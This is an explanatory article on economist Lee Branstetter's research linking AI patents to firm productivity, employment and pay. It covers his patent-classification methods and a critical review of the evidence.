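# Lee Branstetter on AI, Productivity, Jobs and Economic Policy

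## Who is Lee Branstetter, and what does he ask about AI?

Lee Branstetter is an economist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh who studies how new technologies change companies, jobs and national economies. In his research on artificial intelligence, he asks whether it will end a long period of slow productivity growth and how it will affect workers. *Quantifying the Impact of AI on Productivity and Labor Demand*, a draft from about 2024 by Alderucci, Baviskar, Branstetter and five colleagues, describes a public debate between optimists and skeptics. The optimists expect rapid growth and widespread prosperity, while the skeptics expect mass joblessness and stagnant wages for everyone outside a small elite. Branstetter investigates by identifying firms that already invent AI technology, mainly from their patents, and tracking their output, employment and pay.

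### Career and posts

Branstetter earned a Ph.D. in economics at Harvard in 1996. He taught at the University of California, Davis, Dartmouth College and Columbia Business School before joining Heinz College, Carnegie Mellon's school of information systems and public policy, in 2006. He now holds the James M. Walton chair in economics and public policy there. He is a research associate of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which publishes many of the working papers in American economics. In 2011 and 2012 he was the senior economist covering trade and investment on the White House Council of Economic Advisers.

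Carnegie Mellon University's pages differ on whether Branstetter is still a nonresident senior fellow of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank. The university's expert page, *Lee Branstetter*, still lists him as one. His profile at its Institute for Strategy and Technology, also titled *Lee Branstetter*, dates the fellowship from 2013 to 2024, so it has ended. According to the same profile, he "has also served" as director of the Future of Work Initiative, which leaves open whether he still runs it.

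The initiative is part of the Block Center for Technology and Society, which opened at Carnegie Mellon in 2019 with a gift from Keith Block, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and his wife, Suzanne Kelley. The Block Center's *About Us* names another Heinz College economist, Michael Luca, as the center's director. According to Carnegie Mellon's *The Future of Work Initiative*, the program's researchers track how new technology affects the U.S. labor market, develop policies to share the benefits more widely, and use advanced technology to help people whom technological change has left behind. Some of the work is regional and practical. According to Carnegie Mellon's *Grace Klein*, the initiative's program manager co-wrote southwestern Pennsylvania's successful $63 million application to a federal development competition and led the team that produced a 2021 report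 on innovation for the state government.

Before he studied AI, Branstetter worked mostly on innovation and trade, with a particular interest in Japan and China. He studied how patent laws affect technology transfer between countries, whether joint research consortia make their member firms more inventive, and whether Chinese subsidies raise the productivity of the firms that receive them.

### Productivity, general purpose technologies and skill

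Labor productivity is output per worker. Branstetter's AI research measures it as either revenue or value added per employee. Value added is revenue minus the cost of materials and other purchased inputs. Government statisticians usually divide output by hours worked. The National Academies, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), call productivity growth the most important determinant of higher living standards in the long run.

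A firm can raise output per worker simply by buying more machines. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output that remains after economists account for measured labor, capital and other inputs. In the simplest case, with labor and capital only:

growth in output per worker = growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per worker)

Suppose output per worker rises by 3 percent while capital per worker rises by 6 percent, and capital earns a third of all income. The extra capital accounts for 2 of the 3 percentage points, and TFP growth is the remaining 1. Because TFP is a residual, it includes better technology and management, but also any mistakes in measuring the inputs.

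Lasting accelerations in productivity have tended to come from general purpose technologies, which spread across the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge that AI appears to have all three traits. Alderucci and colleagues agree, and see this as a reason to expect delayed productivity gains. A similar machine learning algorithm can work in a combine harvester, a jet, a bank or a travel agency, but someone who knows the industry has to adapt it first. Each industry must therefore invest in its own inventions and skills before it sees much return.

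They cite electricity as a precedent, a comparison they take from the economic historian Paul David. Inventors had produced the basic technology for electrifying American factories decades before manufacturers applied it widely. When manufacturers did, U.S. productivity growth rose sharply and stayed high. Some firms and industries had adopted it much sooner and benefited years or even decades before the rest. On this account, weak national productivity figures in a technology's early years are a poor guide to its eventual effect. Baily, Byrne and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about generative AI, which produces text, images and code. They say it has the characteristics of a general purpose technology, but that economies have historically been slow to absorb such technologies.

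The argument from delay can be used to explain away any disappointing number. Testing it requires finding the early adopters and measuring their gains.

Higher productivity alone would not determine how workers fare. Economists call technological change "skill-biased" when it raises demand for skilled workers relative to less skilled ones. If the supply of skilled workers doesn't keep pace, the pay gap between the two groups widens, even at firms that are growing and hiring. Branstetter and his coauthors therefore examine how much earnings vary within firms, as well as output and employment.

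### From software to AI

Branstetter came to AI through his research on software. In *Going Soft* (2013), Arora, Branstetter and Drev set out to explain why American information technology firms had pulled ahead of Japanese ones after the gloomy predictions of the late 1980s. They argued that the process of invention had changed. They measured how often non-software IT patents cited software patents, reasoning that a citation shows an inventor drawing on earlier knowledge, and corrected for the growing number of software patents available to cite. An IT patent granted in 2003 was almost 3.2 times as likely to cite a software patent as one granted in 1990. Patents from Japanese inventors were significantly less likely than others to cite software patents.

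The authors then asked whether this shift had affected the performance of large listed firms between 1983 and 2004. One test compared the number of patents each firm obtained with its spending on research and development (R&D). Another used the stock market, through the equation

V = q(A + βK)

where V is the firm's market value, A its tangible assets, K its accumulated R&D, and q the market's average valuation of a dollar of assets. The coefficient β shows how highly investors value a dollar of accumulated R&D compared with a dollar of plant and equipment. On both tests American firms improved relative to Japanese ones, and they improved most in the branches of IT where invention relied most on software. Much of the difference in financial performance disappeared once the authors took account of how software-intensive each firm's own inventions were.

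Arora and colleagues point to a shortage of software engineers to explain why Japanese firms did not simply follow. Skilled software engineers were probably scarce worldwide in the 1990s, and American firms could recruit from abroad. Japanese companies' research in the United States was also much more software-intensive than their research at home, which suggests that the local supply of engineers mattered more than national management habits. Arora and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and it is indirect.

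In *Get With the Program*, Branstetter, Drev and Kwon (2015) examined whether the same thing happened outside electronics. They studied 229 listed firms from 18 countries in four industries: cars and car parts, aerospace and defense, medical devices, and pharmaceuticals. By then a state-of-the-art pacemaker could contain 80,000 lines of code and the Chevrolet Volt, an electric car, more than 10 million. From 1981 to 2005, firms whose inventions drew more on software obtained more patents per dollar of R&D, and investors valued their R&D more highly. Drug companies differed from the rest because software had changed how they discovered medicines but not the medicines themselves. Leaving them out did not alter the main results. As in electronics, there were signs that firms did better where software engineers were plentiful.

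The AI research follows much the same plan. It uses patents to trace a technology's spread into unrelated industries, compares firms that invent with it to those that don't, and attributes part of the difference to scarce expertise. *Quantifying the Impact of AI Innovation and Diffusion*, a short paper Branstetter wrote with the computer scientist Eduard Hovy, cites both software studies in arguing that firms at the frontier need a few researchers trained by leading academic scientists. The AI work goes further by also examining output per worker. Patents per R&D dollar measure how well a firm invents, and stock market value reflects investors' approval, but a firm can do well on both without getting more output from its workers. To measure that output, Branstetter needed records of what firms produce and whom they employ.

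### The 2017 productivity forecast

Between the software studies and the AI results, Branstetter and Sichel (2017) wrote *The Case for an American Productivity Revival*, a policy brief for the Peterson Institute. They predicted that U.S. labor productivity growth, which had averaged 0.5 percent a year since 2010, would probably rise to 2 percent or more. They named four likely sources: improvements in healthcare, wider use of robots, online learning, and the globalization of invention. They said the outcome would also depend partly on policy, including federal support for basic science, skilled immigration, open trade and a stronger safety net for displaced workers. AI was not one of the four sources, but they mentioned machine learning as something industrial companies were investing in.

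They argued in part that official statistics understated how inventive the economy was. *The Ingredients for a US Productivity Revival* (2017), a Conversable Economist blog commentary that quotes the brief at length, includes their argument about microprocessors. Official price indexes followed the price of each chip model over time, which worked while the prices of older chips fell whenever better ones appeared. From the mid-2000s, Intel kept its posted prices roughly stable, so the index showed little change even when each new chip was far more powerful than the last. A quality-adjusted index that Sichel had helped build showed rapid price declines, and hence much faster technical progress. Branstetter and Sichel made a similar point about investment. Spending on buildings and equipment had fallen as a share of the economy, but spending on software, research, training and organization had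 risen enough to keep investment's total share fairly stable.

Productivity growth has since reached the pace they forecast. Output per hour outside farming grew 2.2 percent a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It grew 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025.

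So the forecast's number was good, but the causes it gave remain unproven. Output per hour depends on investment, management and workers' skills as well as technology, so we cannot tell from the total whether healthcare, robots, online learning or global research raised it. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, whose effect on national productivity still appears small.

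The recovery also changes Branstetter's original question. Alderucci and colleagues wrote that aggregate productivity growth "remains stuck at slow rates", which is no longer true. Growth since 2019 matches the average since 1947, so the question now is whether AI can push growth above that average. The worry about workers remains. In the same release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that workers' compensation made up 53.0 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Many things besides AI could explain the low share, but it shows that pay can grow more slowly than output.

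### Why study the firms that invent AI?

Early movers may hold the evidence, but the existing data made them hard to identify. The U.S. Census Bureau had surveyed large samples of firms about AI adoption, meaning the use of AI whether or not the firm invented it. Alderucci and colleagues report that only 3 to 6 percent of eligible firms in those surveys had adopted any form of AI, and that adopters were mostly very large. The surveys did not record when a firm had started using AI, and they covered too few years to compare firms properly before and after adoption. They had not shown a strong link between adoption and faster productivity growth.

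Experiments, by contrast, could show convincingly that an AI tool caused a gain, because researchers gave it to some workers and withheld it from others. But a gain in one workplace may not carry over to another, let alone to a whole economy. Other economists had used recruitment data, treating the hiring of AI specialists as a sign of investment in AI. Firms that hired these specialists grew and introduced more products, but the economists found no robust effect on productivity growth.

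A fourth line of research, common in the wider debate on AI and jobs, scored occupations by their exposure to AI. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) explains that researchers built the early scores from descriptions of each occupation's tasks and from expert assessments. These scores indicated which jobs AI could affect, but they included no observations of firms using it.

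All this evidence has improved since Branstetter's project began. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) linked occupations' exposure to AI with monthly payroll records. It found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Surveys also now find many more AI users. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed U.S. executives, reports that adoption is widespread but shallow, and that measured productivity gains lag behind the gains executives perceive. The gap that Branstetter set out to fill has therefore narrowed, but the evidence is still weakest on the link between AI and measured productivity across many industries.

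Branstetter and his colleagues used patents to get around the missing dates. A patent identifies the owner of an invention and roughly when the inventors made it. The Census Bureau holds confidential records on the owner's output and workforce, even for private companies that publish almost nothing. By linking patents to these records, they could compare a firm before and after it began to invent AI, in any industry where firms patent.

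If such comparisons show that the first firms to invent with AI are already much more productive because of it, Branstetter and Hovy write, this "augurs well" for the wider U.S. economy, since other firms should follow as the technology spreads. The weakest step in this reasoning is from the first firms to the rest. Firms with AI patents are far larger and somewhat older than the typical American firm, and smaller ones may lack the staff or money to copy them. Some of the early gains might also come at the expense of competitors, which would make the national gain smaller. Alderucci and colleagues acknowledge the fear that a few leading firms will take most of the benefit, and think their data can test it. The history of electricity supports the idea that gains spread, but perhaps slowly, because the factories that electrified first were up to decades ahead of the national surge in productivity.

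## How does he find AI inventions in patent records?

To compare firms, Branstetter and his colleagues first have to decide which patents count as AI. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has long sorted patents into several hundred classes, one of which, class 706, is for artificial intelligence. But an invention often goes into the class for the product it improves. A learning algorithm that steers a combine harvester may end up among harvesters, and one that screens loans among financial systems. Alderucci and colleagues concluded that a search limited to class 706 or a few keywords would miss far more AI inventions than it found.

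Searches for keywords such as "neural network" make few false identifications but miss many AI inventions, especially those in which AI is only one component. Applicants want broad legal protection, so they may describe a model trained on a certain kind of data without naming the type of model. Keyword searches remain in use, partly because they are easy to update. For example, the method in the OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) combines patent classes with a list of AI terms.

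### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers judge a patent search by two measures, which they often combine into a third:

precision = AI patents correctly found ÷ all patents labeled AI

recall = AI patents correctly found ÷ all AI patents that exist

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a collection contains 100 AI patents. A keyword search returns 20 patents, of which 18 are AI patents. Its precision is 90 percent, but its recall is 18 percent, and its F1 score is 0.30. A second search returns 110 patents, of which 85 are AI patents. Precision falls to 77 percent, recall rises to 85 percent, and F1 rises to 0.81.

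### The first method

An earlier project led by Dean Alderucci, an experienced patent lawyer, had identified 330 AI patents by hand. The team added patents from class 706 as provisional examples of AI, took non-AI examples from other classes, and trained a simple model to find the words that best separated the two groups. They ranked patents by those words and read 50 to 100 documents at several points down the list. Near the top they found non-AI patents that used AI vocabulary, and further down they found AI patents that lacked it. This gave them 1,200 labeled patents, half of them AI.

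A second model, trained on those 1,200, scored every patent in class 706. The researchers quickly checked its most confident decisions and carefully read 350 uncertain cases. They finished with 1,000 AI patents and 1,000 others, and set aside a tenth of these for testing.

They then trained seven classifiers on the patents' abstracts, claims and descriptions. Four were statistical models that ignored word order and gave extra weight to words common in one patent but rare in others. The other three were neural networks that used word order.

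| Classifier | Type | F1 on test patents |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Statistical | 0.765 |
| Logistic regression | Statistical | 0.885 |
| Linear support vector machine | Statistical | 0.890 |
| Convolutional network | Neural | 0.901 |
| Recurrent network | Neural | 0.905 |
| Random forest | Statistical | 0.910 |
| Hierarchical attention network | Neural | 0.911 |

Classifiers with similar scores could still classify particular patents differently. For each pair of classifiers, the researchers took the 25 to 30 patents on which the two differed most, which gave them a "challenge set" of 328 hard cases to label by hand. Some errors were crude, such as when a model had learned to react to the words "training" or "network". Other cases would be hard for a person too, such as patents with stock phrases about possible statistical modeling, or image processing that prepares pictures for an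 AI system but may not be AI itself.

The researchers used these cases to train a combined model on the words of each patent and the scores from all seven classifiers. On a harder test of 298 patents, a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, reached an F1 of 0.886 with both inputs and 0.839 with the words alone.

Alderucci and colleagues applied the combined model to every U.S. patent granted from 1990 to 2018. It gave 146,952 patents a score of at least 0.7, including 52,896 that scored at least 0.95. They call these thresholds 70 and 95 percent confidence and rely mainly on the stricter one. The score is only the model's estimate, so it does not guarantee that 95 percent of the patents in the smaller set are really AI.

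The strict threshold matters because AI patents were much rarer in the full records than in the test. A classifier that correctly labels 90 percent of AI patents and 90 percent of all others would, given 100 of each, find 90 AI patents and mislabel 10 others as AI, for a precision of 90 percent. Given 10,000 patents of which only 200 are AI, it would find 180 and mislabel 980 others, and its precision would drop to 16 percent. A good F1 score on a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to errors in the full records.

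### Why other counts differ

Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern had found 13,615 AI patents granted between 1990 and 2014. They counted all patents in class 706 and in class 901, which covers robotics, and added patents with certain keywords in the title. Alderucci and colleagues searched every class and the full text, so they found many more. They also left out robot arms and sensors unrelated to a machine's ability to learn or reason. Part of the gap comes from the four extra years they covered, since AI patenting was growing quickly.

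The USPTO's own database is much larger. At 95 percent confidence it contained about 290,000 patents, including roughly 46,000 of the 52,896 in Branstetter's set. That overlap is 87 percent of his team's patents but only 16 percent of the USPTO's. The two groups agree on a core of AI patents, but the USPTO's researchers define AI more broadly. Their database counts a patent if it falls into any of eight fields, among them AI hardware and "planning and control". Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, acknowledge that this definition is broad and includes older, more general technologies.

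A patent titled "Harvester with adjustable threshing drum" might describe a machine that photographs the grain and uses a model trained on earlier photographs to set the drum's speed. An examiner would probably file it under harvesters, and the title contains no AI keyword, so Cockburn and his coauthors would miss it. Branstetter's first method should find the trained model in the description, and the USPTO's should find it under vision or planning and control. If the machine instead used a fixed rule that slows the drum whenever the grain is damp, Branstetter's method should exclude the patent, but the USPTO's might still include it under planning and control.

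Errors explain some of the disagreement as well. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put the original USPTO database's precision at 40.5 percent and its recall at 37.5 percent. The 2023 update uses a better language model and harder training examples, but of the documents that at least one version labeled AI, 55 percent had the label in only one. Pairolero and colleagues note that patent examiners also made errors when they labeled a random sample for the original database, with a precision of 35 percent and a recall of 82 percent.

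Fang and colleagues report 97.0 percent precision and 91.3 percent recall for their classifier. But they tested it on examples from the USPTO's training data, where most of the non-AI patents were chosen for being far removed from AI. Such patents are easier to classify than borderline cases. Their classifier labels 876,668 U.S. patents from 1976 to 2023 as AI, so estimates of the total still differ despite the higher test scores.

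### PaLLaFi, the rebuilt method

Large language models made the first method outdated. Baviskar, Branstetter and colleagues present a replacement, PaLLaFi ("Patent Labeling via Language Models and Fine-Tuned Inference"), in their June 2026 slides, *Quantifying the impact of AI invention on productivity*. PaLLaFi covers about 7.3 million U.S. patents granted from 1990 to 2024.

The team labeled about 2,000 patents by hand and used them to compare models. Five were smaller language models that learn from labeled examples. The others were 13 versions of general-purpose models, which classified patents from instructions and at most a few examples. PaECTER, a small model specialized in patents, and the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 performed best.

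Next the researchers drew about 22,000 patents from across the period, so that the training data would reflect changes in AI vocabulary. Gemma 3 helped label them, people checked the labels, and the team retrained PaECTER on the labeled patents. PaECTER then makes a first pass through all 7.3 million patents, and Gemma 3 makes the final classification in a second pass.

The new method may miss technical detail that the old one could catch. According to *PaECTER* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, it can process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and its developers trained it on titles and abstracts. If the harvester patent's abstract didn't mention the trained model, PaECTER could screen out the patent before it reached Gemma 3.

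Using Gemma 3 for both the training labels and the final decision carries another risk. *Large Language Model Consensus and Corpus-Adaptive Topic Modeling* (2026) warns that a single language model can give consistent answers that are systematically wrong. Its remedy is a majority vote among three models, though they may share the same mistakes. PaLLaFi relies instead on human checks, which work only if the checkers agree on what counts as AI.

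### Where AI invention happens

AI patents rose from 539 in 2000 to more than 6,300 in 2018 by the stricter count. Within the United States, inventors clustered in Silicon Valley, Seattle, Austin and New York. Image analysis and data processing were the most common classes, but AI patents appeared in a very wide range of others, as one would expect of a general purpose technology. Using its broader definition, the USPTO also found that patents containing AI had spread from about 9 percent of technology categories in 1976 to more than half by 2020.

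American inventors dominate the U.S. records. The 2026 slides place Japan second, ahead of China and South Korea, and show that Japan was much closer to the United States in the early and middle 1990s. The decline fits Branstetter's earlier finding that Japanese firms fell behind as invention came to depend on software. But Japan's high rank is somewhat at odds with the 2024 draft, in which Alderucci and colleagues dismissed another study's large Japanese total as almost certainly a product of hardware patents and noted that many people in the industry thought Japanese firms were far behind in AI.

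### Is the United States ahead of China?

In the data to 2018, inventors in mainland China had fewer U.S. AI patents than inventors in Taiwan. Alderucci and colleagues acknowledged that inventors usually patent at home first, which inflates the American share. But they argued that Chinese inventors would take a considerable risk by leaving valuable technology unprotected in such a large market. They concluded that the data did not support the idea that the United States was falling behind. According to Orrell (2025), in *New Approaches to Characterize Industries*, Branstetter took the same view at a March 2024 workshop, saying that China lagged and that Japan was America's closest peer.

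The argument assumes that Chinese firms expect to sell in the United States. A company that serves Chinese factories or government agencies has little reason to pay for an American patent. In *Knowledge and Technology Transfer*, the U.S. science statistics agency, NCSES, prefers international patent families for global comparisons because not every inventor seeks U.S. protection.

The figures have also changed since 2018. Fang and colleagues find that China's patent office has granted more AI patents than the USPTO every year since 2020. In 2023 it granted 183,302, against 48,197 in the United States. This is partly because China grants far more patents overall; AI made up about a fifth of all patents at both offices. Chinese companies have also become more active in the United States. They received 11 percent of all U.S. patents in 2025, not only AI patents, according to IFI Claims' *2025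 U.S. Trends & Insights*.

Branstetter and his coauthors distrust Chinese patent totals because government subsidies encourage filing and the Chinese patent office may accept inventions that are not very new. Evidence on quality favors the United States. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that China leads in AI patent grants, publications and citations to those publications, but that American patents have more impact. It also reports that American organizations produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with China's 35. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.*, the United States received only 12.1 percent of AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 but more than half of later patents' citations to AI patents. Older patents have had longer to collect citations, so this measure favors countries that started early.

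Fang and colleagues find that investors value listed Chinese firms' AI patents more highly than the firms' other patents, as they do in America. Chinese AI inventors still draw more on recent American technology than American inventors draw on recent Chinese technology.

The evidence therefore supports an American lead in influential inventions and leading models, but the small number of Chinese patents in the United States cannot establish that lead. In Orrell's volume, Branstetter, Hovy and Tambe propose a better test, which is to apply their methods directly to Chinese patents and compare quality as well as numbers.

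### What patents leave out

AI inventions that firms keep secret don't appear in patent records, and leading developers are becoming more secretive. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size or training data volume of several of their most resource-intensive models. Other developers give their work away. GitHub, a site for sharing software, hosts 5.6 million AI projects. Alderucci and colleagues say some industries invest heavily in AI but rarely patent, which is one reason the researchers also track elite AI talent.

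Patent data also lag behind invention. Most applications become public 18 months after filing, and the team counts only patents the USPTO has granted, so data to 2024 probably capture little of the generative AI boom. At the 2024 workshop, the economist Diane Coyle questioned whether such labor-intensive methods could provide timely measurements on a large scale. PaLLaFi reduces the labor but can't shorten the delay in patent data.

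Finally, patents do not record AI adoption. A manufacturer may patent an AI system it never uses. A bank that buys an AI fraud detection system would count as a firm without AI in Branstetter's comparisons. If the system has made the bank more productive, including the bank in the comparison group makes the gains from AI look smaller than they are.

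## What happens to productivity, jobs and pay at firms that invent AI?

Branstetter's team linked AI patents to the confidential Census records using a "crosswalk" that matches patent owners to firms. Its builders compared names and addresses. When several firms matched, they looked for the inventors in a separate file of workers and their employers. In the 2024 draft, Alderucci and colleagues linked about 85 percent of their AI patents to a firm this way.

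In 2018, about 2,600 firms held at least one AI patent. These firms averaged 657 workers, compared with 154 at firms with any kind of patent and 17 at all U.S. firms. They paid about $103,400 per worker, compared with $40,200 at all firms, and a third of them were multinationals.

The size figures are rough and hard to reconcile. The 450 manufacturers with AI patents averaged 5,253 workers in 2017, or 2.4 million people in all, which is more than the 1.7 million implied for all 2,600 firms a year later. A 2020 version of the study by Alderucci and colleagues put the average at 18,200 workers. By any of these figures, AI inventors are far larger than ordinary firms. Big multinationals tend to be productive anyway, so we would learn little about AI by simply comparing the two groups.

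### How the estimates work

Economists often describe a firm's output as the product of its inputs. Alderucci and colleagues add AI invention to the usual formula:

Q = K^α × L^β × A^φ × e^ε

Here Q is output, K is capital, L is the number of workers, A is a measure of AI invention, and ε covers everything else. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and subtracting log L gives output per worker. The authors then drop the remaining labor term and estimate

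log(Q/L) = α log K + φa + ε

where a is 0 until a firm's first AI patent and 1 from then on. The coefficient φ is the number they are after.

They estimate it in two ways. A fixed effects model compares each firm with itself over time, which removes any advantage that never changes, such as a good location. It uses other firms in the same industry and year to estimate what would have happened without AI patenting. The weakness is that a firm may change in other ways just as it begins to patent AI. If it hires a better chief executive, for instance, the estimated effect of AI would include the results of that hire.

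The event study adds a closer comparison. For each AI inventor, the researchers looked for a firm without AI patents that had the same age, main industry, home state and size group. They also matched single-site firms with single-site firms. If several firms matched, or none matched exactly, they chose the firm closest in employment that year and in the three years before. They found a partner for 87 percent of the inventors, then subtracted each partner's change from the inventor's.

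### Output and employment

The 2024 draft covers 1997 to 2018. Its fixed effects estimates are for manufacturing only, because the Census Bureau measures capital accurately only there.

| Outcome after the first AI patent | Method | Coefficient | Percent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales per employee | Fixed effects, manufacturing | 0.272 | 31 |
| Value added per employee | Fixed effects, manufacturing | 0.225 | 25 |
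| TFP | Fixed effects, manufacturing | 0.083 | 9 |
| Employment | Event study, all industries | 0.138 | 15 |
| Revenue per employee | Event study, all industries | 0.164 | 18 |

The coefficients are differences in logarithms, so the percentage change is 100 × (e^coefficient − 1). Branstetter usually quotes the coefficient as a percentage, which slightly understates the larger gains.

Suppose firms A and B each have 1,000 workers and $300,000 of revenue per worker. A applies for its first AI patent, while B never does and stays the same. The event study implies that A will average about 1,148 workers over the next five years, with revenue of about $353,000 per worker, making its total revenue 35 percent higher than B's. By the fifth year, the employment coefficient reaches 0.274, which gives A about 1,315 workers.

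Additional AI patents are associated with additional productivity gains. RIETI's *Quantifying the Effect of AI Invention on Productivity* (2026), a summary of a talk Branstetter gave in Tokyo in June, gives a productivity increase of 6 to 15 percent for each doubling of a firm's AI patents. This range appears to treat the 2024 coefficients, which run from 0.057 for TFP to 0.148 for sales per employee, as percentages. The coefficients imply an increase of about 4 to 11 percent per doubling.

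The gains are smaller when AI is defined more broadly. For patents that only the USPTO's broader database counts as AI, the sales coefficient falls to 0.117 and the TFP coefficient falls almost to zero. This suggests that the TFP gain comes from AI rather than from patenting in general. But these patents are still associated with 12 percent higher sales per employee, so part of the headline sales gain probably reflects inventive firms' stronger performance in general.

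Two of the three manufacturing estimates have also changed a lot. In the 2020 version, the coefficients were 0.084 for sales per employee, 0.089 for value added per employee and 0.070 for TFP. The first has since more than tripled and the second has grown two and a half times, while the third has hardly changed. Between the versions, the team added two years of data, linked more patents to firms and began comparing firms within the same industry and year. The TFP estimate deserves the most trust because it has changed the least.

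Even that one lacks support from matched firms. When the authors compared matched manufacturers in 2020, they found no significant change in sales per employee or total factor productivity, and value added per employee fell by about 7 percent. The 2024 draft reports matched results for revenue per employee across all industries, but none for manufacturing productivity. In 2020, revenue per employee rose in most sectors, but not in manufacturing or finance. RIETI's summary describes the gains as broad-based, but Baviskar and colleagues list differences between types of firms as future work.

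### Production workers and pay

Manufacturers showed no detectable fall in their share of production workers after they began patenting AI. A fall might be expected if AI invention favored skilled workers, because economists usually treat production workers as less skilled. The fixed effects estimate is 0.008, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Production workers made up 60 percent of staff at manufacturers with AI patents in 2017, against 72 percent at all manufacturers, but the AI inventors already had a smaller share before their patents began.

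The result for pay is harder to interpret because it has changed. The team measures pay mainly by the 90-10 earnings ratio. If a firm's 90th-percentile worker earns $150,000 and its 10th-percentile worker earns $30,000, the ratio is 5. The data come from quarterly payroll records and include bonuses and income from stock options. The researchers capped the highest earnings and dropped people who had just joined or were about to leave.

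In 2020, Alderucci and colleagues found widening pay gaps within firms using both methods. The 90-10 earnings ratio rose about 4.5 percent in the fixed effects model for manufacturing and 1.1 percent among matched firms. Their accompanying slides included the heading "AI widens within firm earnings inequality". In March 2024, Branstetter and Hovy still said that AI invention created greater inequality within firms.

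The later 2024 draft repeated the fixed effects result, at 4.2 percent, but not the matched result, which was now −0.005 with a standard error of 0.021. Alderucci and colleagues concluded that the earlier widening mostly reflected characteristics of the firms that invent AI, such as their size and industry. In their June 2026 slides, Baviskar and colleagues reported "No apparent impact (yet) on income inequality."

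It would be more accurate to call the effect "not detected" than "absent". The new matched sample had 33,500 observations, compared with 704,000 in 2020, when each inventor could have many partners. The standard error is large enough that the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 4.5 percent to a rise of nearly 4 percent, a range that includes the 1.1 percent rise found in 2020. RIETI's summary also reports no significant change as firms accumulate AI patents, but the 2024 draft found a significant rise with its fixed effects model and didn't test accumulation in its matched analysis.

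National inequality can rise even if the pay gap inside each firm stays the same. Firms that invent AI pay far more than the average employer, so inequality can rise if they grow while low-paying firms don't. Answering a question at the June talk, Branstetter said the history of information technology gives some grounds for expecting inequality to worsen modestly, but he called the outcome uncertain. He noted that AI gives less skilled people access to high-level analysis, which could put pressure on the highly skilled.

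### Did AI cause the gains?

Alderucci and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it would be "premature" to treat their results as strong evidence of cause and effect. Branstetter also accepted, in the undated policy brief *The Impact of AI Invention*, that the team could not confirm causality. The causal claims have since become stronger. Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025) say in *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI* that their event studies "point to a causal effect of AI innovation on firm productivity". RIETI's summary describes the matched comparison as the closest thing to causal inference short of a randomized trial.

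That last claim goes too far, because researchers can sometimes find variation in AI use that firms did not choose. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, used firms' historical patterns of hiring from particular universities. Branstetter's team has no equivalent, so a firm's decision to pursue AI may be a sign that it was already improving.

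This is a serious worry because of the year-by-year estimates for revenue per employee, which show the gap between inventors and their partners relative to the year of the first AI application.

| Year relative to first AI application | Revenue per employee | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.162 | 0.023 |
| −1 | −0.128 | 0.032 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | −0.015 | 0.157 |
| +2 | 0.025 | 0.224 |
| +3 | 0.070 | 0.233 |
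| +4 | 0.031 | 0.245 |
| +5 | 0.044 | 0.274 |

The revenue coefficient rises by 0.206 between the second year before the application and the fifth year after it. Almost four-fifths of that rise occurs by the application year. Of the estimates for the years after the application, only the third year's is significantly above zero. The headline figure of 0.164 is large mainly because it compares the later years with a low starting point.

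Firms do their research before they apply for a patent, and may start using an invention before they finish the paperwork. This could explain the pattern, because the AI effect would then begin before the first application. But the same pattern would appear if firms whose sales were already recovering had more money to spend on AI, and these data can't separate the two explanations.

It is also hard to reconcile with RIETI's summary, in which productivity gains begin one to two years after filing and reach nearly 30 percent within five years. In the 2024 draft, the estimate close to that size is for employment, not productivity. The summary doesn't specify which data its figure comes from.

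The evidence on employment looks more convincing, since employment at AI inventors and their comparison firms followed similar trends before the patent application and diverged sharply afterward. But some of that early similarity comes from the method, because the researchers used past employment to choose many of the comparison firms. They did not match on earlier innovation, so an AI inventor could be paired with a firm that had never patented anything, and any difference between inventive and uninventive firms would count as an effect of AI.

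### The Compustat results

The team's best reply so far comes from Compustat, a database of listed companies' accounts. Baviskar and colleagues linked their rebuilt set of AI patents to about 6,000 companies from 1990 to 2024 and estimated

log Y = α log K + γ log L + δ log T + controls + fixed effects

where Y is value added and T is the stock of AI patents. Because the equation already accounts for capital and labor, δ measures the link between AI patents and TFP. The controls include R&D spending, so a bigger research budget is less likely to pass for an AI effect. A separate event study matches firms on employment, capital, R&D and industry, and follows them for five years on either side of the first AI patent. The researchers report significant TFP gains both when firms start patenting AI and as their patents accumulate.

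This answers part of the objection about earlier innovation and shows that the link holds in newer data. It is not a fully independent check, because many large AI inventors are probably in both the Census and Compustat samples. It also leaves out private firms. At the June talk, the economist Sadao Nagaoka argued that the team should also control for non-AI patents and separate AI research spending from other research spending. He warned that the usual sequence from research to patent to higher productivity could distort the timing. Branstetter replied that earlier comparisons of AI and non-AI patents had given consistent results.

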